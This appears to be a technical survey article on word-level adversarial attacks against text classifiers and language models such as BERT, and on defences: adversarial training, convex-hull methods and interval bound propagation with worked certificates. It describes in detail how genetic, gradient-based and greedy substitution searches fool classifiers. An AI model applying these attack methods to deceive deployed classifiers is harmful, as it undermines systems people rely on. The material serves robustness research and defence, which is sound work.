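# Guaranteed robustness to word-level attacks on language models

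## Word substitution attacks and what a guarantee against them says

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email. Many neural-network classifiers that score around 90% on ordinary test texts change their label when someone replaces a few words with near-synonyms. Researchers call a replacement chosen to cause such a mistake a word-level adversarial attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by whether they alter characters, words, whole sentences or a mixture. It divides most defences into adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data; perturbation control, which tries to detect or undo the alterations; and certification, which aims to prove that, for a given text, no alteration from a specified set changes the label.

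Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, print a film review that opens "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". Their classifier labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. They replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence.

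The attacker in this experiment has black-box access, meaning it can submit texts and see the model's label and confidence but cannot look inside the model. To change a word, the search takes the eight nearest words in a space that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart, discards those that fit badly with the surrounding words, and keeps the one that most raises the model's confidence in the wrong label. A genetic algorithm then combines promising versions of the text, changing at most 20% of the words. The attack fooled the classifier on 97% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment, though this doesn't show how closely the substitutes keep the meaning.

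Larger models are also vulnerable. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) deleted each word in turn to measure its influence on the classifier's prediction, then replaced the most influential words first. On reviews from IMDB, a standard collection of 50,000 film reviews, the attack reduced the language model BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing an average of 6.1% of the words.

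### The set of permitted texts

A proof must cover a fixed set of texts, which the 2018 attack did not define. It looked up each word's neighbours using the already altered text, so one swap could allow or forbid the next, and repeated replacements could take a word far from the original. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) instead fixed the lists of permitted words in advance, based on the original text. For a text x with words x₁ to x_L, the substitution set S(x,i) contains the words that may stand at position i, including x_i itself. The perturbation set B(x) contains every text formed by choosing one permitted word at each position. If the only permitted changes are "best" to "better", "made" to "delivered" and "films" to "movies", B(x) has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members.

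In general the size of B(x) is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets:

|B(x)| = |S(x,1)| × |S(x,2)| × … × |S(x,L)|

A short review of twenty words, with five choices for each word, has 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, possible texts. A computer that classified a million texts a second would need three years to check them all. Jia and colleagues report a median of 10^31 permitted texts per IMDB review and a maximum of 10^271. Checking the median review at the same speed would take about 3 × 10^17 years. The attack by Jin and colleagues queried BERT an average of 1,134 times per IMDB review. We can't calculate the exact fraction of texts it tested from these figures because the two groups used different lists of substitutes, but such a search clearly leaves almost all permitted texts untested.

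Some researchers limit how many words may change at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allows at most δ substitutions per text. With the same twenty words and five choices, a limit of three changes leaves 1 + 80 + 3,040 + 72,960 = 76,081 possible texts, few enough for a computer to enumerate. In the paper's word-level experiments on single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), the largest set had 49 texts at δ = 1 and 5,136 at δ = 3. Without a proof, enumeration is the only way to learn a model's exact behaviour, and it becomes impractical after a few more substitutions.

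### Four accuracies

Write f(x) for the model's answer and y for the correct label. Papers in this field report up to four percentages, and much confusion comes from reading one as another. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, set them out as follows, in slightly different notation:

- Clean accuracy is the share of test texts with f(x) = y.
- Attack accuracy is the share with f(a(x)) = y, where a(x) is the member of B(x) that a particular search a comes up with.
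- Robust accuracy is the share with f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x).
- Certified accuracy is the share for which some method has proved that f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x).

Robust accuracy is the quantity everyone wants, and for sets of 10^31 texts nobody can compute it directly for an ordinary model. The other measures fence it in. A model that is right on all of B(x) is right on whatever the search returns, so attack accuracy can only be equal to robust accuracy or higher. A text with a valid proof is a text on which the model is robust, so certified accuracy can only be equal or lower:

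certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

A better search lowers the upper limit and a better proof technique raises the lower one, while the model itself stays exactly as it was. An attack accuracy that looks good may therefore reflect a poor search. Huang and colleagues give the sentence "you 've seen them a million times", which their classifier correctly labelled negative. With up to three typos, each replacing a letter by a neighbour on the keyboard, it has 2,951 variants. HotFlip, a search that uses the model's gradients to choose its edits, found none that changed the label. Exhaustive enumeration found that "sern" for "seen" was enough. The sentence counts as a success in attack accuracy and as a failure in robust accuracy. (Huang and colleagues call clean accuracy "nominal" and exhaustively checked robust accuracy "oracle".)

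The gap between the two limits can be narrow, or so wide that the limits are almost useless. Jia and colleagues tested two networks of the same type on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. The first, whose training data included randomly altered reviews, had an attack accuracy of 35.2% and a certified accuracy of 0.3%, so its robust accuracy on those reviews could lie anywhere in between. The second, which they had trained specifically so that proofs would succeed, scored 75.0% and 74.2%, so its robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point.

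The randomly augmented network may also be robust on some of the 99.7% of reviews for which robustness was not proved. The usual proof methods compute a range that is certain to contain every outcome the permitted texts can produce, but it may also contain outcomes that no permitted text produces. If every outcome in the range is correct, the model is robust. If the range includes a wrong outcome, the proof fails, even though there may be no permitted text that produces that outcome.

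The invented figures below show how this affects the measures. The margin is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

| Review | Margin on original text | Lowest margin the search found | True lowest margin over B(x) | Proved lower limit on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −1.9 |
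| C | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| D | 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| E | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.6 |

Clean accuracy is 80% (all but E), attack accuracy 60% (A, B and C), robust accuracy 40% (A and B) and certified accuracy 20% (A alone). In practice, nobody sees the fourth column. Without it, B and C look alike, because the search found no successful attack on either and the certificate failed on both. Yet the model is robust on B and vulnerable on C. The amount by which the certificate fails doesn't reveal this difference either, since the proved limit is much worse for B than for C. Showing that a model is vulnerable on a text requires producing a member of B(x) that the model gets wrong.

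### What the guarantee is relative to

Huang and colleagues describe a certificate as holding for a given network and test input, under a stated specification of what may change.

A certificate covers only the substitutions allowed by B(x), so it doesn't apply to a synonym missing from the list, an inserted or deleted word, or a reordered sentence. Jia and colleagues had substitution lists for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and any word outside it could not change. Training for high certified accuracy therefore strongly favors classifiers that rely on those unchangeable words. They considered this a legitimate way to raise certified accuracy but a poor way to make a model robust, so they deleted such words from the reviews before classification. Certified accuracies from different papers are also hard to compare because they depend on the substitution sets used. If one model scores 75% against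 one set and another scores 70% against a much larger one, a reader can't tell from those figures which model is more robust. The results can be compared only when one set contains the other, because a proof for the larger set also covers the smaller.

Further training changes the model's weights, so old certificates no longer apply. Each new review also needs its own computation. A certified accuracy of 74.2% on a test set estimates how often that computation will succeed on similar reviews, but it proves nothing about any particular new review. Since the correct label for a new review is unknown, a method can prove only that the model's answer stays the same over all of B(x), and that answer may be wrong.

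### The parts of a model that matter for proofs

Proving something about B(x) requires following the permitted words through the model's arithmetic. The model first turns each word w into a word vector φ(w), a list of numbers (300 in the GloVe vectors that Jia and colleagues started from). Words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. The substitution lists usually come from a different set of vectors, so two permitted substitutes may be far apart in the classifier's vector space, which makes proofs harder.

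The vectors then pass through layers. A basic layer multiplies its input z by a table of learned weights W, adds a learned vector b, and applies a simple function σ to each resulting number, giving σ(Wz + b). A common choice of σ, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The last layer outputs one score per label, and the model answers with the label that scores highest. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same weights to each short run of neighbouring words. An LSTM reads the text word by word and carries a running state from each word to the next.

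Attention lets each position in a text draw on the others. For one position, the model computes a score s_j for every position j, usually as a dot product of two vectors, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of position j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_L))

It then averages the positions' vectors using those weights. Changing a word changes both the vectors and the weights, so the calculation multiplies two uncertain quantities. In a basic layer, W is fixed and only z is uncertain.

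BERT is a well-known Transformer, a network built mainly from attention and basic layers. The version that Jin and colleagues attacked has 12 layers, each with 12 parallel attention computations, 768 activations per position and 110 million parameters. The networks in the early certification work had far fewer layers. BERT's developers trained it on a large body of unlabelled text, a stage called pre-training. Users then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples of their own task. Each fine-tuned copy is a different model and would need its own certificates.

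BERT also does not store a vector for every word. Subword tokenisation splits a word missing from BERT's vocabulary into smaller pieces that are in it, and each piece takes up a position. Two permitted words can therefore take up different numbers of positions, even though every text in B(x) has the same number of words.

### Typos

Several important experiments on certification use misspellings instead of synonyms. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) surveys research on them. The same definitions apply, with S(x,i) now the set of permitted spellings of the word at position i. Jones and colleagues let an attacker make one edit inside every word (insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters) without changing the first or last letter. Under that rule, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants, or about 144 spellings per word on average, whereas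 a synonym list typically holds a handful of words. The review sentences in SST-2, the two-label version of SST, average 10^97 variants.

Misspellings also enter a model differently from synonyms. A synonym is normally a known word with its own vector. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, point out that in a model with one vector per word, a typo usually produces a string outside the vocabulary, and the model maps all such strings to a single "unknown" symbol. The attacker can erase "beautiful" from the review but can do little else to it. A model that uses subword pieces receives "beuatiful" and every other misspelling as distinct inputs, so the attacker can try them one after another. In their experiments, a single edit per sentence, chosen from all the edit types they studied, lowered accuracy on SST from 79.2% to 58.6%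 for a word-level LSTM and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT. BERT ended up less accurate than the LSTM even though subword pieces can preserve parts of a misspelled word.

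## Adversarial training and what exhaustive search found, 2018–2021

Most published defences for text use some form of adversarial training, according to the survey by Goyal and colleagues. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each training text:

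minimise over θ: the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ the maximum of loss(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in B(x) ]

The inner step searches B(x) for the text with the highest loss, and the outer step changes the weights to lower the loss on that text. A different text may then have the highest loss, so the search has to run again at every training step. If the search always found the maximum, it would also give guarantees for the training texts. With two labels, a maximum loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the model gives the correct label a probability above one half for every text in B(x). A search that covers only part of B(x) may miss the maximum, so a low loss on the text it returns doesn't guarantee a low loss on the others.

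### Why the method for images fits words badly

For images, researchers usually run the inner search with projected gradient descent (PGD). A pixel is a number, so they can compute the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. They move all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, pull the image back if the total change exceeds a limit ε, and repeat.

Alzantot and colleagues explain why this doesn't carry over to text. Readers can see any change to a word, but they can't see a tiny change to every pixel of an image. Words are also discrete, so the loss has no gradient with respect to a word. It has a gradient with respect to the word's vector, but a step along that gradient normally ends at a point that isn't the vector of any word.

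Their search works with real words and needs no gradients. It starts with 60 versions of the text, each with one word replaced, and ranks them by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The best version passes unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm makes each of the others from two parents, drawn at random but favouring those with high probabilities. It takes the word at each position from one parent or the other at random, then makes one more replacement. The search stops when the model mislabels a version or after 20 generations. It succeeded on 97% of the IMDB reviews, compared with 52% for a greedy search that made the same kind of replacement without a population. Researchers still attack text classifiers this way, as in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

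The search is too slow to run during training. A successful attack on an IMDB review took 43.5 seconds on average on one graphics processor. At that rate, attacking each of the 25,000 training reviews once would take more than twelve days, and training normally passes over the data several times. Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their 2019 comparison for this reason.

Alzantot and colleagues tried a version that required less computation. They generated 1,000 adversarial reviews against a normally trained model, added them to the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of those 1,000 reviews correctly but was no more robust than the old one on the test set. They took this as a sign of how varied the attacks are. The experiment also falls well short of the min-max objective, because the added reviews exploited the old model's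 weaknesses and the researchers didn't search for new attacks on the new model as it trained.

Data augmentation skips the search and trains on texts drawn at random from B(x). It works much better on short texts than on long ones. Jia and colleagues tested it on SNLI, where the model must decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence, which has about nine words on average. For a small attention-based model, augmentation raised attack accuracy from 40.3% to 70.8%, close to the 73.7% that certified training achieved. On IMDB, where a review can run to hundreds of words, augmentation never came near the robustness of certified training, even when the number of random copies per review was varied from 1 to 64. Even on SNLI, Jia and colleagues could certify only 1.4% of examples for the augmented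 model, against 72.4% for the model with certified training.

### A search fast enough for training

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients while still choosing real replacements. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at some position. For a model that looks up a vector for each symbol, their estimate of what happens when symbol b replaces symbol a comes to:

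estimated change in loss = g · (φ(b) − φ(a))

One forward and one backward pass through the model give g at every position, and so an estimate of the effect of every possible replacement. Measuring these effects directly would take a separate run for each replacement. To make several changes, HotFlip keeps a few promising altered texts, recomputes the gradients for each, and adds another change. The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two vectors. Where the loss curves, the estimate can favor the wrong replacement, and the search can miss a successful attack.

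Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to train a classifier that reads news articles letter by letter. To save time, they made all the changes to a training text at once, after a single gradient computation, but they ran the full search at test time. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered articles. Adding adversarial noise to the letter vectors, instead of changing the letters themselves, reduced it only to 87.43%. The researchers attributed the high remaining rate mainly to the difference between the two searches, since the model had trained against the weaker one.

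HotFlip had far fewer options when substituting words, because it required each substitute to have a similar vector and the same part of speech as the original, and ruled out changes to very common words. Under these rules, it found successful attacks of one or two words on only 41 sentences from SST, 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

### The comparison by Huang and colleagues

None of these experiments could show how many attacks the searches had missed. Huang and colleagues kept the perturbation sets small enough to check every member, so they could measure robust accuracy directly. They compared four ways of training the same kind of network:

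- Normal training uses only the original texts.
- Data augmentation adds a randomly altered version of each text, with half of the weight in the loss.
- Adversarial training gives that half to an altered version found by HotFlip.
- IBP training minimises a loss computed from limits on the model's scores that hold for every permitted text.

The networks were small, with one convolutional layer and one to three further layers. In the word-level experiment, the attacker could replace a word with a substitute from a database of paraphrases if both were the same part of speech. In the character-level experiments, the attacker could replace a letter with the character on a neighbouring key of an American keyboard. The attacker could make up to three changes to a sentence from SST and up to two to an article from AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. All figures are percentages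 of the test set.

| Experiment | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy (HotFlip) | Robust accuracy (exhaustive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| | Data augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| | IBP | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| SST, words | Normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| | Data augmentation | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
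| | IBP | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| AG News, characters | Normal | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| | Data augmentation | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| | IBP | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

On SST with typos, adversarial training beat IBP training by 4.8 points in clean accuracy and by 1.8 points in accuracy against HotFlip. Yet its robust accuracy, the share of sentences on which the network withstood every permitted set of typos, was only 25.8%. HotFlip missed a successful attack on nearly half of the test sentences (about 890 of 1,821). Compared with normal training, adversarial training raised accuracy against HotFlip by 38.4 points but robust accuracy by only 15.5 points, so much of what the network had learned was specific to HotFlip.

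With word substitutions, by contrast, HotFlip missed attacks on only 2.2% of the sentences. One was a positive review saying that Hollywood "too rarely provides" a certain kind of romp. The classifier labelled it negative when "gives" replaced "provides". Adversarial training came within 1.9 points of IBP training in robust accuracy and was 3.3 points better on unaltered sentences, so anyone who expected few attacks might reasonably prefer it.

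Huang and colleagues relate the difference to the size of the perturbation sets. The largest set had 5,136 texts in the SST word experiment and 1,436,026 in the SST character experiment. Suppose a network misclassifies one altered text in 100,000, at random. A set of 5,136 would then contain a mistake about 5% of the time, while a set of 1,436,026 would almost always contain at least one, and about 14 on average. These figures are only illustrative, because real mistakes cluster around particular words and letters, but a larger set still gives an attacker more chances and contains more texts that a fast search could miss.

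Size can't be the whole explanation, though. The AG News sets had up to 260,282 texts, about fifty times as many as the largest word-level set, yet the adversarially trained network's accuracy under the HotFlip attack was only 3.9 points above its robust accuracy. Adversarial training on AG News raised robust accuracy more than accuracy under attack. Two changed letters are a much smaller part of a news article than three are of a single sentence, which probably helps. The word-level network also used fixed, pre-trained vectors, while the character-level networks learned their own.

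The results strongly support certification when the attacker can choose from a large set of texts. A model can have good accuracy under attack but very low robust accuracy, and the gap was largest in the experiment with the largest sets. Enumeration is also least practical for large sets. Huang and colleagues could not go beyond three typos on SST or two on AG News, while computing IBP's limits takes about two runs of the model however many changes the attacker may make. When the sets hold only a few thousand texts, enumeration already gives the exact robust accuracy, so certified training is less useful.

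The table also doesn't establish how well adversarial training works in general. Its low score on SST typos came from a network trained against one fast search, and a stronger search during training might have done better. The robust accuracies of the IBP-trained networks also come from enumeration, so they show that IBP training made small networks robust, whether or not a proof would succeed on every text.

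### Training on points between words

From 2019, many researchers returned to using gradients and accepted altered vectors that match no real word. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) adds a perturbation of total length at most ε to the word vectors of a text. Each of the K steps in the search for a perturbation needs a forward and a backward pass, so PGD with K steps takes roughly K times as much computation as normal training. The backward pass also yields the gradient for the model's weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients over all K steps and uses the average to update the weights, so the model learns from K altered versions of the text instead of only the last.

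Zhu and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary texts, and they raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They describe an attacker who can move vectors freely as strictly stronger than one who must choose real words, but this is true only if the permitted region contains the vectors of the real substitutes, which a small ε doesn't ensure.

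The shape of the region matters as well. Imagine a word with the vector (0, 0) whose two substitutes have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2). A circle of radius 1 around the word contains neither substitute. A circle of radius 2 contains both, but also (−2, 0), which might belong to a word with the opposite meaning. The smallest box around the three points, which is the kind of region IBP starts from, contains the distant corner (2, 2). The triangle between the three points is the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains them all. This is their convex hull, and every point in it is a weighted average of the permitted words' vectors:

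v = w₁φ(s₁) + … + w_Tφ(s_T), with every w_j ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_T = 1

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, train on points from this hull. Their method, DNE, draws the weights at random, then adjusts them by gradient steps that raise the loss, keeping them positive with a sum of one. Training also includes the synonyms of each synonym. At test time the model combines its predictions for several random points around each word, so an attacker who has already swapped a word has moved the region those points come from. In one experiment on IMDB, leaving out the synonyms of synonyms reduced accuracy under the genetic attack from 75.4% to 30.4%, and leaving out the gradient steps reduced it to 40.8%.

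For an LSTM on IMDB, Zhou and colleagues report 77.2% accuracy under the genetic attack with DNE, 64.3% with IBP training and 32.0% with adversarial training on word replacements. Clean accuracy was 88.2% with DNE and 76.8% with IBP. But for a simpler model that averages the word vectors, adversarial training and DNE both scored 77.2%. Their results also depended heavily on the attack. On SNLI, BERT models trained and tested with random synonym replacement scored 72.7% against a greedy search called PWWS, one point better than DNE. Under the genetic attack they scored only 27.0%, while DNE scored 61.6%.

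*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses the same hull in a method called ASCC. A gradient search can end at an even mixture of eight synonyms, which no attacker can type. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the entropy of the weights, −Σ w_j log w_j, from the search's objective. The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and largest when all the words share it equally. In one experiment, removing the penalty lowered accuracy against PWWS from 75.7% to 61.6%.

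Dong and colleagues also compared regions of different shapes. Under the genetic attack on IMDB, their LSTM scored 20.1% after training within a ball, 64.7% after IBP training and 79.0% with ASCC. Their CNN scored 36.7%, 75.0% and 78.2%. The low scores for the ball support their argument that it represents word substitutions badly. ASCC's lead over IBP is harder to interpret because ASCC gives no lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas Jia and colleagues had certified 74.2% of the reviews for their IBP-trained CNN. The SST experiment had shown how far robust accuracy can fall below accuracy under attack. ASCC's convex hull contains every permitted substitution, but a gradient search inside it can miss the worst point.

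### The 2021 benchmark

By then, most of the many existing defences had been tested against only a few attacks, under rules that varied from paper to paper. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven of them on BERT under the same rules. An attacker could consider at most 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words in an AG News article or 10% in an IMDB review. Each altered text had to pass an automatic test of similarity to the original. The defenders could not see the attacker's synonym list and had to build their own.

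The table gives some results against TextFooler, Jin and colleagues' attack, which had reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 13.6%. Adversarial data augmentation adds adversarial examples generated in advance to the training data.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
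| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 90.4 | 28.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 87.8 | 19.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |

FreeLB++ is the benchmark team's modification of FreeLB. They removed the limit ε and let the search take more steps, so it could move much further from the original vectors. FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy under attack by TextFooler on both collections, without any loss of clean accuracy, but six other defences did better against BERT-Attack on AG News.

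DNE and ASCC did much worse than in their original papers, partly because their synonym lists no longer matched the attacker's. When Li and colleagues gave them the attacker's list, accuracy on AG News rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC, still below FreeLB++. They recommended that later studies keep the list hidden from defenses, since a real attacker need not limit itself to the words on it. This is also a fair objection to certificates that assume a fixed list.

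The benchmark's figures are still accuracies under attack, and its rules deliberately limited the attacks. Li and colleagues capped the number of queries at 50 times the length of the text and excluded genetic searches, which were slow and performed poorly under that cap. They argued that almost no model could keep a high accuracy against an attacker with unlimited queries. They also found that a defence can score much higher merely by making the search harder. SAFER, a randomised smoothing method, combines the model's predictions on randomly altered copies of a text. Its accuracy against TextFooler on AG News was 31.8% when it averaged the scores and 78.6% when it took a majority vote, with the same clean accuracy. Replacing one word often leaves the vote unchanged, so the search gets no information about which replacements are worth keeping. The team used averaged scores in its main comparison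 and warned that the voting results might reflect a lack of good attacks on voting.

The benchmark did not include an IBP-trained BERT. Zhou and colleagues had left the same entry blank in their table a year earlier because they did not know whether IBP could be applied to BERT.

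## Interval bound propagation for text, 2019

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst text that a search finds, and the search may miss a worse one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) approaches the worst case from the other side. It computes a number that the loss can't exceed on any permitted text:

loss on the text a search finds ≤ highest loss over B(x) ≤ IBP's upper limit

Lowering IBP's limit far enough therefore forces the highest loss down too.

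Interval arithmetic is older than computer science. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, notes that scientists have long used intervals to track measurement errors through a calculation, and that papers began applying them to neural network verification in 2018. In 2019, Jia et al. and Huang et al. brought interval bound propagation (IBP) to text at the same conference. Four members of Huang's team had already worked on IBP for image classifiers.

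### From a list of words to a box

IBP starts with a lower and an upper limit for every number that enters the network. For images these limits are usually part of the problem: if an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1, a pixel of 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A substitution set is a handful of separate points instead. Jia and colleagues enclose the points in the smallest box whose sides are parallel to the axes. For coordinate j of the word vector at position i, the limits are:

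l_ij = the smallest φ(w)_j over all w in S(x,i)

u_ij = the largest φ(w)_j over all w in S(x,i)

A review of 200 words with 300 numbers per word therefore needs 120,000 limits, whether B(x) has a thousand members or 10^31. Treating the positions separately loses no precision at this stage, since the attacker also chooses each word independently. But the box for each position also contains points that are not the vector of any permitted word.

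A small invented network shows the whole calculation. It reads a review of one word, and each word has a vector of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The network computes

h₁ = x₁ − x₂

h₂ = x₁ + x₂

score = h₁ − h₂ + 1.5

with a ReLU applied to h₁ and h₂, and labels the review positive if the score is above zero. The attacker may use any of three words, one of which is the original.

| | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
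|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Substitute A | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Substitute B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| IBP limits | 0.8 to 1.4 | 0.0 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.0 | −0.3 to 2.1 |

### Rules for each kind of layer

An affine operation multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds a constant, a·z + b. Its output is highest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. The easiest way to compute this uses the middle of each input interval and its radius, or half-width:

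middle of the output = a · (l + u)/2 + b

radius of the output = |a| · (u − l)/2

where |a| means that every weight loses its minus sign. In the example, x₁ and x₂ have middles of 1.1 and 0.3, each with a radius of 0.3. So h₁ has a middle of 0.8 and h₂ a middle of 1.4, and both have a radius of 0.6. Opposite signs can cancel in the middles but never in the radii. A whole layer needs one multiplication by W and one by |W|, which is why IBP costs about as much as running the model twice.

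For an activation function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, the sigmoid or tanh, applying it to both limits gives the new limits. A ReLU turns the interval from −1 to 3 into the interval from 0 to 3. In the example, the limits on h₁ and h₂ are already above zero, so the ReLU does not change them.

These rules are enough for a convolutional network. LSTMs and attention also multiply activations by each other, and Jia and colleagues worked out the rules they needed. If one factor lies between l₁ and u₁ and the other between l₂ and u₂, the extreme products are among these four:

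l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂, u₁u₂

When two numbers are each known only to lie within a range, their product lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of their limits. An LSTM, for example, controls how much of its running state to keep by multiplying the state by a "gate" between 0 and 1. If the gate lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and a number in the state lies between −1 and 2, the four products are −0.2, 0.4, −0.9 and 1.8, so the result lies between −0.9 and 1.8. An attention score is a dot product, which is a sum of products, so adding the lower limits of those products gives its lower limit, and adding the upper limits gives its upper limit.

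The rule gives exact bounds when the two factors vary independently, but the bounds can be much too wide when they don't. If z lies between −1 and 2, then z × z lies between 0 and 4. The rule gives −2 to 4 because it treats the two copies of z as independent.

Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one, has its own rule. Position c gets its greatest possible weight when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

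upper limit for position c = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + the sum of exp(l_j) over all other positions j)

The lower limit swaps the roles of l and u. For two positions whose scores both lie between 0 and 1, the rule puts each weight between 0.27 and 0.73, and both extremes are possible. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately and then dividing would give an upper limit of 1.36, which no weight can reach. The better rule still loses some information, since the two upper limits add up to 1.46 and the later calculation does not record that the weights must add up to one.

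### The certificate and why it can fail

The last step of the example is another affine operation. The score has a middle of 0.8 − 1.4 + 1.5 = 0.9 and a radius of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so IBP puts it between −0.3 and 2.1.

Each rule gives an interval that contains every value the operation can produce from inputs within their limits. The input box contains every permitted word, so the final interval contains the score of every permitted text. With two labels and a single score, a positive review is certified if the lower limit is above zero. With more labels, the correct label's lower limit must be above the upper limit of every other label. In Albarghouthi's example, the first label's score is between 0.1 and 0.2 and the second's is between 0.3 and 0.4, so the second label always scores higher. If the second interval started at 0.15, the two would overlap and the proof would fail.

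Interval bound propagation can't certify the example, although all three words score above zero, because its lower bound on the score is −0.3. That bound combines h₁ = 0.2 with h₂ = 2.0. These values can't occur together, because within the box h₁ is 0.2 only at (0.8, 0.6) and h₂ is 2.0 only at (1.4, 0.6).

Albarghouthi attributes this kind of error to the fact that intervals don't capture how values depend on each other. His simplest example is a network that computes −x and adds it to x. The output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval rules give −1 to 1. The example above has a similar problem. The ReLUs change nothing in this box, so the score simplifies to 1.5 − 2x₂, and applying the same rules to this formula gives 0.3 to 1.5, exactly the range of the three true scores. The two calculations differ only in the order of the arithmetic. Usually the score can't be simplified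 this way, because a ReLU whose input can fall on either side of zero doesn't reduce to a single linear formula.

The intervals also widen at each step, from 0.6 for the inputs to 1.2 for h₁ and h₂ and 2.4 for the score, although the true scores span a range of only 1.2.

### Training a model that intervals can certify

If training changes the weight on h₂ from −1 to −0.5, the scores of the three words become 1.7, 2.2 and 1.0. IBP's limits become 0.7 and 2.5, and the review now has a certificate.

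The lowest true score has risen from 0.3 to 1.0, so the network is further from a mistake. The smaller weight also carries less of h₂'s uncertainty into the score, which halves the distance between the lowest true score and the proved limit, from 0.6 to 0.3. A model can therefore become certifiable partly by becoming more robust and partly by becoming easier to analyse. However, the smaller weight raises the score of every review for which h₂ is positive, including negative reviews whose scores should be low, so training has to find weights that work for all of them.

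For a positive review, the usual loss is ln(1 + exp(−score)), which is highest when the score is lowest. Putting IBP's lower limit on the score into this formula gives U, an upper limit on the loss over B(x). In the example, U falls from 0.85 to 0.40. It crosses ln 2, about 0.69, at the point where the certificate begins to hold. Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of U and the ordinary loss:

minimise over θ: the sum, over training examples (x, y), of (1 − κ) × loss(θ, x, y) + κ × U(θ, x, y)

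The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives normal training, and setting it to 1 counts only the worst-case limit. It was 0.8 for the IMDB models and 0.5 for the SNLI models. (Huang and colleagues use κ for the weight on the ordinary loss, so their final value of 0.25 corresponds to 0.75 here.) Training involves no search. The interval rules consist of multiplications, sums, maxima and similar steps, so the program that computes the gradient of the ordinary loss can also compute the gradient of U.

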